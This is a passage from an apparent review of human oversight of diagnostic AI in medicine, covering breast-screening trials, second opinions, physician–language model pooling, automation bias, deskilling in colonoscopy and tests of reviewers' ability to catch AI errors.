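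Recall rates differ too. The Swedish radiologists recalled only about 2% of women. In a Spanish study of 11,998 women that Hernström and colleagues cite, AI-supported double reading raised cancer detection from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, while recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. That study used an earlier group of women for comparison, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI, but it suggests that detecting more cancers may also mean recalling more women in a programme whose readers already recall many.

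MASAI's readers were also unusually experienced. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. They could confidently reject most of the software's strongest warnings. Less experienced readers might recall far more of the women whose mammograms prompted those warnings, or trust a low score too readily. The trial therefore does not support replacing two experts with one novice and AI.

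The results don't automatically apply to another product, or even to another version of the same one. MASAI used Transpara 1.7 with mammography machines from a single manufacturer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model, apparently the same one, on Norwegian examinations. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, about 13% of those cancers would have gone to a single reader with the older version, compared with about 6 or 7% with the newer one. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. An update can evidently change who gets a second reader even if the hospital doesn't change its procedure.

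### The EDITH trial in the United Kingdom

The EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which began inviting women in November 2026, may close some of these gaps. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, recruitment started in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, and nearly 700,000 women should take part over three years.

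The trial will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three arms, according to the trial registry ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025):

- **Standard screening.** Two human readers examine each mammogram.
- **AI as second reader.** The AI assesses the mammogram after one human reader and looks for cancers that the reader may have missed.
- **AI triage.** The AI goes first. One human reads the mammograms with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood, all with knowledge of the AI's result.

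In every arm, disagreements about recall go to a human arbitrator or panel. In the triage arm, mammograms with a very high AI score also always go to arbitration, so the software's strongest warnings are reviewed more formally than they were in MASAI.

EDITH will therefore test two of the main designs against double reading within the same programme. It will also compare a reader who decides before the AI gives its result with readers who already know that result. The number of human readers differs too, so the comparison will not isolate the effect of seeing the AI's result, but it will come closer than any completed trial has. Each centre will use one randomly allocated AI tool, and the researchers will record how results vary with the tool, the readers' experience and the time they spend reading.

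To count as better, an AI arm must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than standard screening. The researchers will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. They share the concern about overdiagnosis. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Gilbert, wants to avoid detecting minor changes that would never cause symptoms, according to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026).

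The first main results will cover detection and recall, before the interval cancers are known. British women are screened every three years, compared with every 18 months to two years for most women in MASAI. A missed cancer therefore has longer to grow, and the full count of interval cancers takes longer to collect. The final analysis will begin only after all the women have had another screening round or more than three years of follow-up. Even if enrolment finishes in November 2028 as planned, that analysis cannot begin before late 2031.

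## Second opinions, panels and double checks outside screening

Most diagnosis is less clear-cut than breast screening. A pathologist chooses between several grades of disease, and a family doctor between thousands of possible diagnoses, often with no later test to confirm the answer. Second opinions reduce errors in these settings too, at least when the experts form their opinions separately. The second person often helps much less when the two share a screen, a conversation or a checklist.

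### Second opinions on breast biopsies

Pathologists sort breast biopsies into four broad categories, from least to most serious: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and invasive cancer. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used the readings of 115 American pathologists, who each independently judged 60 biopsies from a set of 240. Three experienced breast pathologists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case.

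Single readings disagreed with the reference 24.7% of the time overall. The rate was 3.9% for invasive cancer, 12.9% for benign tissue, 15.9% for DCIS and 52.2% for atypia. The researchers deliberately included many difficult biopsies, so the overall rate is higher than a laboratory should expect in ordinary work.

Elmore and colleagues then simulated second opinions by combining these readings. If two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, a third reading decided the matter by majority, and if all three differed, the middle category won. The researchers compared 12 strategies, which varied in the cases that received a second opinion and in the experience of the pathologists. Five results show the range:

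| Strategy | Readings that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|
| One pathologist | 24.7% |
| Second opinion only if the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Second opinion if the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Second opinion on every case | 18.1% |
| Second opinion on every case, using only pathologists who see at least ten breast biopsies a week | 14.3% |

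About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. In the simulation, getting second opinions on invasive cancer was the only strategy that made no statistically significant difference, because pathologists seldom misdiagnose it. The requirement may still be worthwhile because the treatment can be drastic.

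When every diagnosis of atypia or worse received a second opinion, the share of benign biopsies that ended up with too serious a diagnosis fell from 12.9% to 6.0%. But this rule could not help a patient whose cancer the first pathologist had called benign. Similarly, if a hospital sent only an AI's positive results to a second expert, that expert would not catch disease the AI had missed.

The pathologists' own doubts helped identify which cases needed a second opinion, although second opinions also reduced errors on cases they considered straightforward. More experienced pathologists also did better. Those who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week disagreed with the reference diagnosis in 21.5% of their single readings. Adding a second opinion from an ordinary colleague brought the disagreement rate to 18.1%, a larger improvement than replacing the first pathologist with a busier one.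 Doing both reduced disagreement the most.

For atypia, more than 34% of final diagnoses were still wrong under every strategy. Some of the improvement may come from the tie-break rule. Atypia lies in the middle of the scale, so if one pathologist says benign, another atypia and a third DCIS, the rule picks atypia. The first two pathologists disagreed on 55.9% of these cases, which suggests that they apply different criteria for atypia. A department may gain more by agreeing on its criteria than by adding another reader.

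A diagnosis counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what three experts decided. Their decision is the standard because treatment changes the course of the disease, so it is hard to tell from follow-up who was right. Second opinions may also achieve less in practice than in the simulation, where pathologists never saw each other's diagnoses. Only about half of pathologists say they typically hide their own diagnosis when they ask a colleague for a second opinion.

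### Rules for pooling diagnoses

In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) investigated when a group does better than its best member. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, they combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors under two rules. The majority rule takes the diagnosis that most doctors gave, and the other rule takes the diagnosis of the most confident doctor.

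Under both rules, as in the study of spine X-rays, a group could outperform its best member only if the members were similarly accurate. The confidence rule needs only two people, but it will favour a doctor who is habitually overconfident. AI could make this worse, because the more confident doctor may simply be the one whose view matched the software's.

Neither rule suits an open-ended diagnosis very well, since three doctors may name three different diseases. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues therefore pooled ranked lists of possible diagnoses in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019). They used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. A disease earned one point each time a respondent ranked it first, half a point for second, a third for third,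 and so on.

For example, three doctors might assess a man with sudden chest pain:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lungs | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 2 |
| Heart attack | 1st | – | – | 1 |
| Tear in the aorta | – | – | 1st | 1 |
| Pneumonia | – | 2nd | – | ½ |

A majority vote on the doctors' first choices would end in a three-way tie. The pooled list puts the clot first because all three took it seriously.

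Barnett and colleagues counted a list of diagnoses as correct if the right one was in the top three. Individuals were correct in 62.5% of cases, pairs in about 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Adding a second person produced more than half of the gain seen with nine. Pairs of non-specialists (77.7%) outperformed individual specialists working on cases in their own specialty (66.3%), though only 54 specialists took part. The cases were written, so the specialists could not use any skill in examining or questioning patients.

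The scoring could have favoured groups, because a single respondent may list only one disease while a pooled list usually fills all three places. But groups of nine also beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points when each person could contribute only one diagnosis and the group could give only one answer. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* criticises the study for relying on people to judge whether a respondent's wording matched the correct diagnosis, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) used simulated groups to show that pooling also helps general practitioners.

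### Why physicians and language models do well together

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) added language models to such groups. They took 2,133 written cases from the same platform, for which physicians had given 40,762 lists of diagnoses, and had five models each list the five most likely diagnoses for every case. A computer program matched different names for the same disease, replacing the hand-scoring used in the earlier study.

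The pooling rule was similar, except that the researchers multiplied each contributor's points by a weight. They calculated the weights from each contributor's accuracy on one-fifth of the cases and tested the groups on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. Weighting reduces the problem that Kurvers and colleagues identified, since a weak member can contribute without outvoting the strong ones. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved a group slightly.

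Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, yet adding one physician to any of them improved its accuracy, because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, it left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician had listed the correct diagnosis in roughly a third of those cases, often in first place. The models listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases that an individual physician missed.

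When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely to agree on a first choice than they were overall. As a result, the right diagnosis collected points from several sources, while the wrong ones collected few. The models agreed with each other much more, particularly when they were wrong. A hospital may therefore learn less from consulting three chatbots than from consulting one chatbot and a doctor.

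Agreement between two people is usually stronger evidence on a diagnosis than on a yes-or-no question. Two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong necessarily give the same answer, but with thousands of possible diseases, they often make different errors. This advantage shrinks when a case has one tempting wrong answer, as seems to have happened in some of the simulated consultations in Madrid. It shrinks further if the physician has read the model's list of diagnoses before writing her own, because the same judgement is then counted twice.

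Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as a likely upper limit for clinical practice, because the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over very common ones. The five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old, and newer ones may make fewer errors for a physician to correct. Nobody had to act on the pooled lists. If a hospital showed one to the doctor treating the patient, that doctor would have new computer output to check, and Zöller and colleagues did not test how well doctors would do that.

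### When the experts talk to each other

Group members in these pooling studies never spoke to each other. Hospitals more often hold meetings. Cancer care in particular relies on multidisciplinary meetings, called tumour boards in the United States, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists discuss each patient. Barnett and colleagues noted in 2019 that there was little evidence of how much group diagnosis improves accuracy, although the US National Academy of Medicine had championed it.

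It is hard to measure what a meeting contributes to a diagnosis. In *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients*, Garcia, Spruill and colleagues (2018) studied patients diagnosed elsewhere who came to a cancer centre in South Carolina for a second opinion. They compared the original radiology, pathology and genetic reports with those produced after the centre's tumour board had reviewed the case and any further tests were complete. A change in diagnosis could therefore come from the discussion, a specialist's fresh look at the old slides or a new scan. The study did not involve AI. When a meeting reviews AI advice, its contribution is even harder to isolate, because the final decision may simply repeat that advice.

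A panel can lose the benefit of independent opinions through discussion. Suppose five members would each be right in 70% of cases, with independent errors. A secret majority vote would be right in about 84% of cases. If they all follow the first speaker instead, the panel is right in only 70%, although the minutes show five experts in agreement. If the first speaker begins by giving the AI's result and nobody objects, the panel is only as accurate as the AI.

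Group members may also defer to the most senior person present. On the online platform, senior doctors were no more accurate than residents and fellows (63.9% and 65.5%), so a group that always deferred to them would have gained no accuracy by doing so. Seniority may matter more with real patients, but a hospital should not assume this.

Voting has a different weakness, because a vote counts opinions without the reasons behind them. For example, an AI might mark a shadow on a patient's lung as probable cancer. Four members of the panel have seen only the scan and agree with the AI, but the fifth, a surgeon, knows that the patient once had radiotherapy there, which can leave a scar that looks like a tumour. She would lose a secret vote four to one, but in a discussion she could change everyone's mind if she mentioned the radiotherapy before the group moved on. A panel can get the benefits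 of both voting and discussion if members write down their opinions first and then discuss the cases they disagree on, with each person saying what they know that the others may not.

### Two people monitoring one machine

Adding a second person did not help catch automation errors in an aviation experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions.

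*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, flew simulated flights with the help of an automated monitor. The monitor failed to announce six events that required a response and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

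They missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The second crew member had no significant effect on either number. If the two members of a pair had each missed 1.85 events independently, the pair would have missed only about 0.6.

The design gave the second person a limited role, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot also had a page of multiplication problems to do. A radiologist who gives second opinions between her own cases is in a somewhat similar position. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it did not help them notice unannounced events. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction had no measurable effect.

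People may also make less effort when they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automation checked it less often and were more likely to miss surprising failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's.

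A loss of that size would remove most of the benefit of a second reader in diagnosis. In the earlier example of 80 cancers, a reader working alone finds 64, and two readers with independent errors find about 77. If each finds 25% fewer because the other is there, they find about 67 together, so the second reader adds about three cancers instead of 13.

In both experiments, participants who expected feedback on their individual performance loafed less, and in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* the advantage of a team returned. A hospital that already records who read each image could provide such feedback at little cost.

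People can also become less careful when the other checker is a machine. Gizmodo reports on *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment in which people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects if they knew that a competent robot had already checked them. A radiologist who knows that software has already read the film may relax in the same way, even if she never looks at its result.

### Double checks on the drug round

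Hospitals have decades of experience with two-person checks, and many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) draws on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital.

The rule applied to 3,563 of those doses. The nurses nearly always did a double check, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. Another 92.5% were "primed", meaning that one nurse said something that could influence the other, such as "This is five millilitres, isn't it?" For these 3,563 doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

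Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when the rule did not require it, and errors were less common with these doses (odds ratio 0.71). People may check more carefully when they have a reason to. But more careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for a check, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

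*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that two checks are better than one. Only three of the studies it reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants performed a median of only one of the seven items on the double-check list.

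### How far these results apply to diagnosis

The aviation results do not transfer directly to diagnosis. The students were novices, they had seconds to respond, and a reliable gauge showed the right answer to anyone who looked. A radiologist has training and usually more time, but has no such gauge. The screening trials and the biopsy simulation show that a second expert can catch errors, and the aviation results do not refute this. They are better evidence of what can go wrong when two people watch the same display and each expects the other to notice a fault.

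Drug rounds also differ in that the nurses were comparing a drug, a dose and a name with a written order, so both had access to the right answer. That is more like checking whether the AI analysed the correct patient's scan than deciding whether a shadow is cancer. But in diagnosis too, staff can follow a two-person rule almost perfectly without making two separate judgements.

Studies in which several people see the same AI output for the same patient provide more direct evidence, but each has a limitation. In the 2025 experiment by He and colleagues, the trainees never conferred, and the researchers combined their answers by computer. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, pairs of radiologists read the high-risk mammograms, and both members could see the AI's score. The trial did not compare these pairs with one radiologist or a blinded pair reading the same mammograms, so it cannot show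 how much the second radiologist contributed.

### What failure looks like in the records

A signature from each reviewer proves very little. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, warns that a documented check was not necessarily an independent or attentive one, and the same is true of a countersigned scan report. A hospital can look for more specific signs:

| Failure | Possible sign in the records | How to investigate |
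|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers follow the AI's mistake | They disagree less often after the software arrives, and later diagnoses contradict results they both approved | Ask experts who cannot see the AI output to re-read a sample of agreed cases |
| Each reviewer relies on the other | They spend less time on images when a second review will follow | Compare each person's misses when working alone and in a pair, on similar cases |
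| The second reviewer copies the first | The second approval comes within seconds, repeats the wording and almost never changes the result | Hide the first opinion for some cases and see whether disagreements increase |
| A meeting follows one person or the AI | The minutes are unanimous, and decisions match the first opinion presented | Compare the decisions with what members wrote down beforehand |
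| One reviewer is much weaker | Arbitrators nearly always side with the other reviewer | Compare each reviewer's original opinions with the final diagnoses |

None of these signs is conclusive. Better software may remove disagreements, and a reader may be fast because they are skilled. Many of the comparisons are also impossible if the hospital keeps only the final report. It needs to save each reviewer's first opinion with a timestamp, and record whether the reviewer could already see the AI output or a colleague's conclusion.

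## Choosing overseers and testing their competence

Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital can easily check a doctor's specialty or course certificates, but neither shows that the doctor will notice when the software is wrong. That depends on four abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others:

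| Ability | Whose job it is | How a hospital can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the diagnosis without AI | The clinician who reviews the output | Unaided readings of past cases whose true diagnosis is known |
| Knowing where this system fails | A medical physicist or data specialist finds out, and the clinician learns the results | Local error figures, and questions to the clinician about them |
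| Judging when to depart from the output | The clinician | Past cases that include known AI errors |
| Having the standing and time to depart from it | Managers provide both | Rotas, written policy, and what happened after recent disagreements |

An excellent radiologist may not know that the software performs badly on images from the hospital's oldest scanner. A data specialist may know this but be unable to read a scan, and either of them may be too junior to get the software switched off.

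### Dividing the work

Clinicians cannot learn where a system fails just by treating their own patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

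Somebody also has to check what the software learned to predict. The same review describes an American program that used past health spending as a measure of illness when selecting patients for extra care. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program selected too few Black patients. It predicted spending accurately, so a doctor checking individual patients would have been unlikely to spot the problem, but a data specialist could find it by comparing the program's scores with patients' actual illnesses.

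*The AI Act* (2025), a commentary on what the law requires of healthcare organisations, divides the knowledge needed in a similar way. Clinicians need to know what AI can do in general, how to interpret the output of the system they use and how to recognise a malfunction. IT staff and medical physicists (the scientists who look after imaging equipment) need to know enough to check input data, keep records and monitor for automation bias. Managers need some knowledge too, because they often decide which systems to introduce.

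Clinicians do not have to understand how the algorithm works internally, according to Tambone and colleagues. A hospital can test what they do need to know with specific questions, such as which patients the manufacturer excluded from its studies, or whether an unmarked image means the software found nothing or could not analyse it.

An overseer's standing and time depend almost entirely on the employer. Tambone and colleagues imagine two clinicians at different hospitals with access to the same validated system. One hospital has trained its clinician and given her the information and support to question the system's output, while the other has only installed the system. They argue that it may not be reasonable to demand the same of both clinicians. Some failures of oversight, such as those caused by an overfull rota, therefore belong in a manager's appraisal.

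### What professional bodies ask for

The European Society of Radiology (ESR) says in *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) that the person who oversees an AI system should be adequately trained for the task the AI performs. Software that interprets scans may therefore need a radiologist to oversee it. This is a sensible starting point because it ties the overseer's qualification to the medical task, so a general course on AI is not enough.

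The statement is less specific about how competent the overseer must be. It recommends that regulations define the overseer's professional role for each application, and offers the society's help in writing guidelines on qualifications. It also recommends research on mental load to find out how much work a person can do before oversight stops being effective. Hospitals currently have no agreed figure for how many AI-assisted scans a radiologist can safely check in an hour.

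Two of the society's other recommendations come closer to a test. The society recommends developing "surrogate measures" of oversight quality, which are indirect indicators a hospital can collect when it cannot observe the quality itself. It also recommends regular training and recertification of radiologists, "with or without AI", to prevent loss of skill. A hospital should want recertification both with and without AI, since a radiologist who performs well with the software may be relying on it heavily.

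The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has gone further for its own field. Its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) makes six key recommendations that a panel agreed by formal consensus. Doctors should be competent in standard endoscopy, learn how AI works, take part in AI education, recognise and counter the biases that arise when people work with AI, and avoid relying on it too much. Hospitals should monitor performance indicators continuously. This last recommendation is particularly useful because endoscopy already has a good indicator of a doctor's performance.

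The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, concentrates on working conditions. Its *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) calls for regular, large-scale training during working hours and for doctors to have the right to disagree with an AI system without repercussions. CPME naturally defends doctors' autonomy, and it also wants healthcare organisations to bear responsibility for errors arising from AI use. But an overseer who fears punishment for disagreeing lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, so on this point doctors' and patients' interests largely coincide.

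Clinicians understandably fear being held liable when they use AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a report cited in the review. The report also advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. These notes would protect the clinician and show the hospital whether its overseers have good reasons for their decisions.

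### Competence by numbers

None of these bodies sets a pass mark for overseeing AI, but medicine has long used case counts to decide who is competent. Breast-screening rules commonly require readers to interpret a minimum number of mammograms, because cancer is rare in screening and those who read few get little practice at finding it. Colonoscopy training relies on similar thresholds. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a study in which trainees needed about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate.

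Meeting a minimum volume shows that someone has had practice, but not that they are good at the task. In Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial, doctors who had done fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies found larger polyps in a higher share of patients than doctors who had done more. The two groups saw somewhat different patients, and the less experienced doctors may have overestimated polyp size, but the result is still a reason not to treat volume as proof of skill.

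Colonoscopy also has a direct measure of performance, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a large trial in which about a quarter of endoscopists failed to reach the recommended rate.

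A minimum number of AI-assisted cases per year would be a poor measure of competence in AI oversight, because a reader can reach any total by accepting every output. It also wouldn't guarantee much practice at catching errors. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 8 in every 1,000 women have cancer, and the software misses 15% of the cancers. She will see 40 women with cancer, and the software will have missed six of them. If she also misses one of those six, she may not find out until the woman returns with symptoms, which makes it hard to learn from the mistakes she most needs to correct.

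A better equivalent would combine three rates: how often the overseer makes the right diagnosis without AI, how often she catches the software's errors, and how often she rejects correct output. The American data on blood-clot alerts showed that agreement rates cannot replace these three.

### Whether training reduces overreliance

Many hospitals will try to produce competent overseers through training, but there is little evidence that training protects against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less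 accurately.

The course did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. But everyone in the trial had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some physicians to a course and others to none, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong suggestions.

Such a trial would also need to measure how often doctors reject correct advice. A course that consists mainly of alarming examples could make them reject more advice of every kind, so that they catch more errors but also dismiss more correct warnings, without getting better at telling the two apart. In Nairobi, where clinicians often ignored valid alerts, coaching seems to have helped by encouraging them to act on more of them. A mammography department where doctors too often accept wrong advice would need different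 training.

Training may also reduce only one kind of error, as it did in Skitka's flight simulations. If the same holds in radiology, a course might teach a reader to question a doubtful mark the AI makes on a scan but leave her just as likely to miss a cancer the AI didn't mark.

A hospital should treat a completed AI course as evidence of a reviewer's knowledge, and test separately whether the reviewer can use that knowledge. It can train half of its reviewers first and compare the two halves before training the rest, which costs little more than training everyone at once.

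### Loss of skill in the Polish clinics

An overseer who was competent when the hospital appointed her may not stay competent. The study by Budzyń and colleagues has become the main evidence for *deskilling*, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after working with AI. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

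The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Colonoscopies done with the software during the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%. The software seems to have helped slightly if that rate is compared with the 22.4% on "off" days, although chance could explain the difference, and not at all if it is compared with the 28.4% before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials, because the doctors in those trials may have become worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison.

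The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on how long the inspections took.

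Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The fall was largest in the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

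Budzyń and colleagues think that regular AI use may have made the doctors less motivated and less focused when working without it. "Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for this, because doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what a polyp looks like. This matters to a hospital because lost attention might return within days of switching the software off, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

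### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

In a trial by Pedersen and colleagues, thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
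| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harmful effect of AI may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided performance.

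This study differed from the Polish one in the product it used, the outcome it measured and when it measured performance, so it was not a replication. The software did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and on average 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. The estimates were also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with odds of finding a polyp from 24% lower to 12% higher.

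Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. Doctors' growing experience over those three years could again have masked a loss of skill. Together, the three studies do not establish that AI causes lasting deskilling, but they are good reason for a hospital to measure its doctors' unaided performance.

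Practising without AI is easier in some specialties than in others. A radiologist can read archived scans without affecting anyone's care. An endoscopist who switches off the software during a real examination may deprive the patient of its benefit, so recorded examinations would be a better way to practise.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier unaided skill to fall back on. If the software marks every obvious polyp or nodule, the trainee may get good results without learning to search the whole image. Nobody would see a decline, because the trainee never had the unaided skill. In 20 years, hospitals would be appointing such trainees, by then consultants, to oversee the software.

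The evidence so far does not show that this is happening. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of endoscopists who had trained with AI than in those of endoscopists who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could have produced the difference. The experiment by He and colleagues raises the separate concern that trainees taught with the same AI may learn the same mistakes.

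Kotter and colleagues want radiology teachers to use AI tools because they expect students to learn faster with them. Teaching with AI is compatible with protecting unaided skill if trainees must also pass a test without AI before they work as overseers. The curriculum by Mori and colleagues similarly requires basic competence in standard endoscopy. A hospital could also ask trainees to write down their own findings before they see the AI's, so that teachers can correct the trainees' own work.

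### A test with known AI errors

A hospital can test whether a reviewer catches errors by giving her cases that it knows the software got wrong. Suppose it mixes 30 such cases with a larger number that the software got right, and asks a radiologist to report them all with the AI output on screen. If she catches 27 of the 30 errors, she scores 90%.

This does not show that she would catch 90% of errors in general, because another 30 cases might have produced a different score. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for several results:

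| Errors caught | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 67% | 47% to 83% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88% to 100% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 98% |

Certifying that a reviewer catches at least 90% of errors requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 90%. A perfect score on 30 cases is not enough. The shortest test that would work has 36 errors, and the reviewer would have to catch all of them. Someone who catches 95% of errors in the long run would do that only about one time in six. With 200 errors, a score of 95% is enough, but few hospitals will have 200 suitable cases.

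A test with 30 errors is much better at revealing a serious weakness. A reviewer who catches only 20 of them almost certainly falls short of 90%, and the hospital can act on that result. The hospital can also combine ten reviewers' results to estimate how well the department performs. Each reviewer should then get different cases, because 300 readings of the same 30 errors would still depend heavily on which 30 the hospital chose.

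The cases the software got right matter as much as its errors, since a reviewer who rejected every output would score 100% on the errors. The hospital should also report missed disease and false alarms separately, because Taib and colleagues found that AI can increase one while reducing the other.

Each reviewer should also read the same cases without AI, several weeks before or after reading them with it. Half the reviewers should start with AI and half without it, so that practice does not favour one condition. If a radiologist misses a cancer both times, she needs more diagnostic training, or the hospital needs a different reviewer for such cases. If she finds it without AI but misses it with AI, she probably has the necessary skill and relied too much on the software.

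### Safeguards for the test

Each test case needs a reliable reference standard, such as a biopsy or the agreement of several experts, to confirm that any AI output presented as an error is wrong. Real errors by the hospital's own software are preferable to invented ones. The software may make different errors after an update, so the hospital will need new cases.

A separate test session is safest for patients, but people who know they are being tested tend to concentrate harder, especially if every fifth output is wrong. The hospital can get a more realistic result by adding anonymised old cases to the normal queue at a low rate. But if only one in 50 of these test cases contains an error, a reviewer has to read 1,500 of them to see 30 errors, which could take a year or more.

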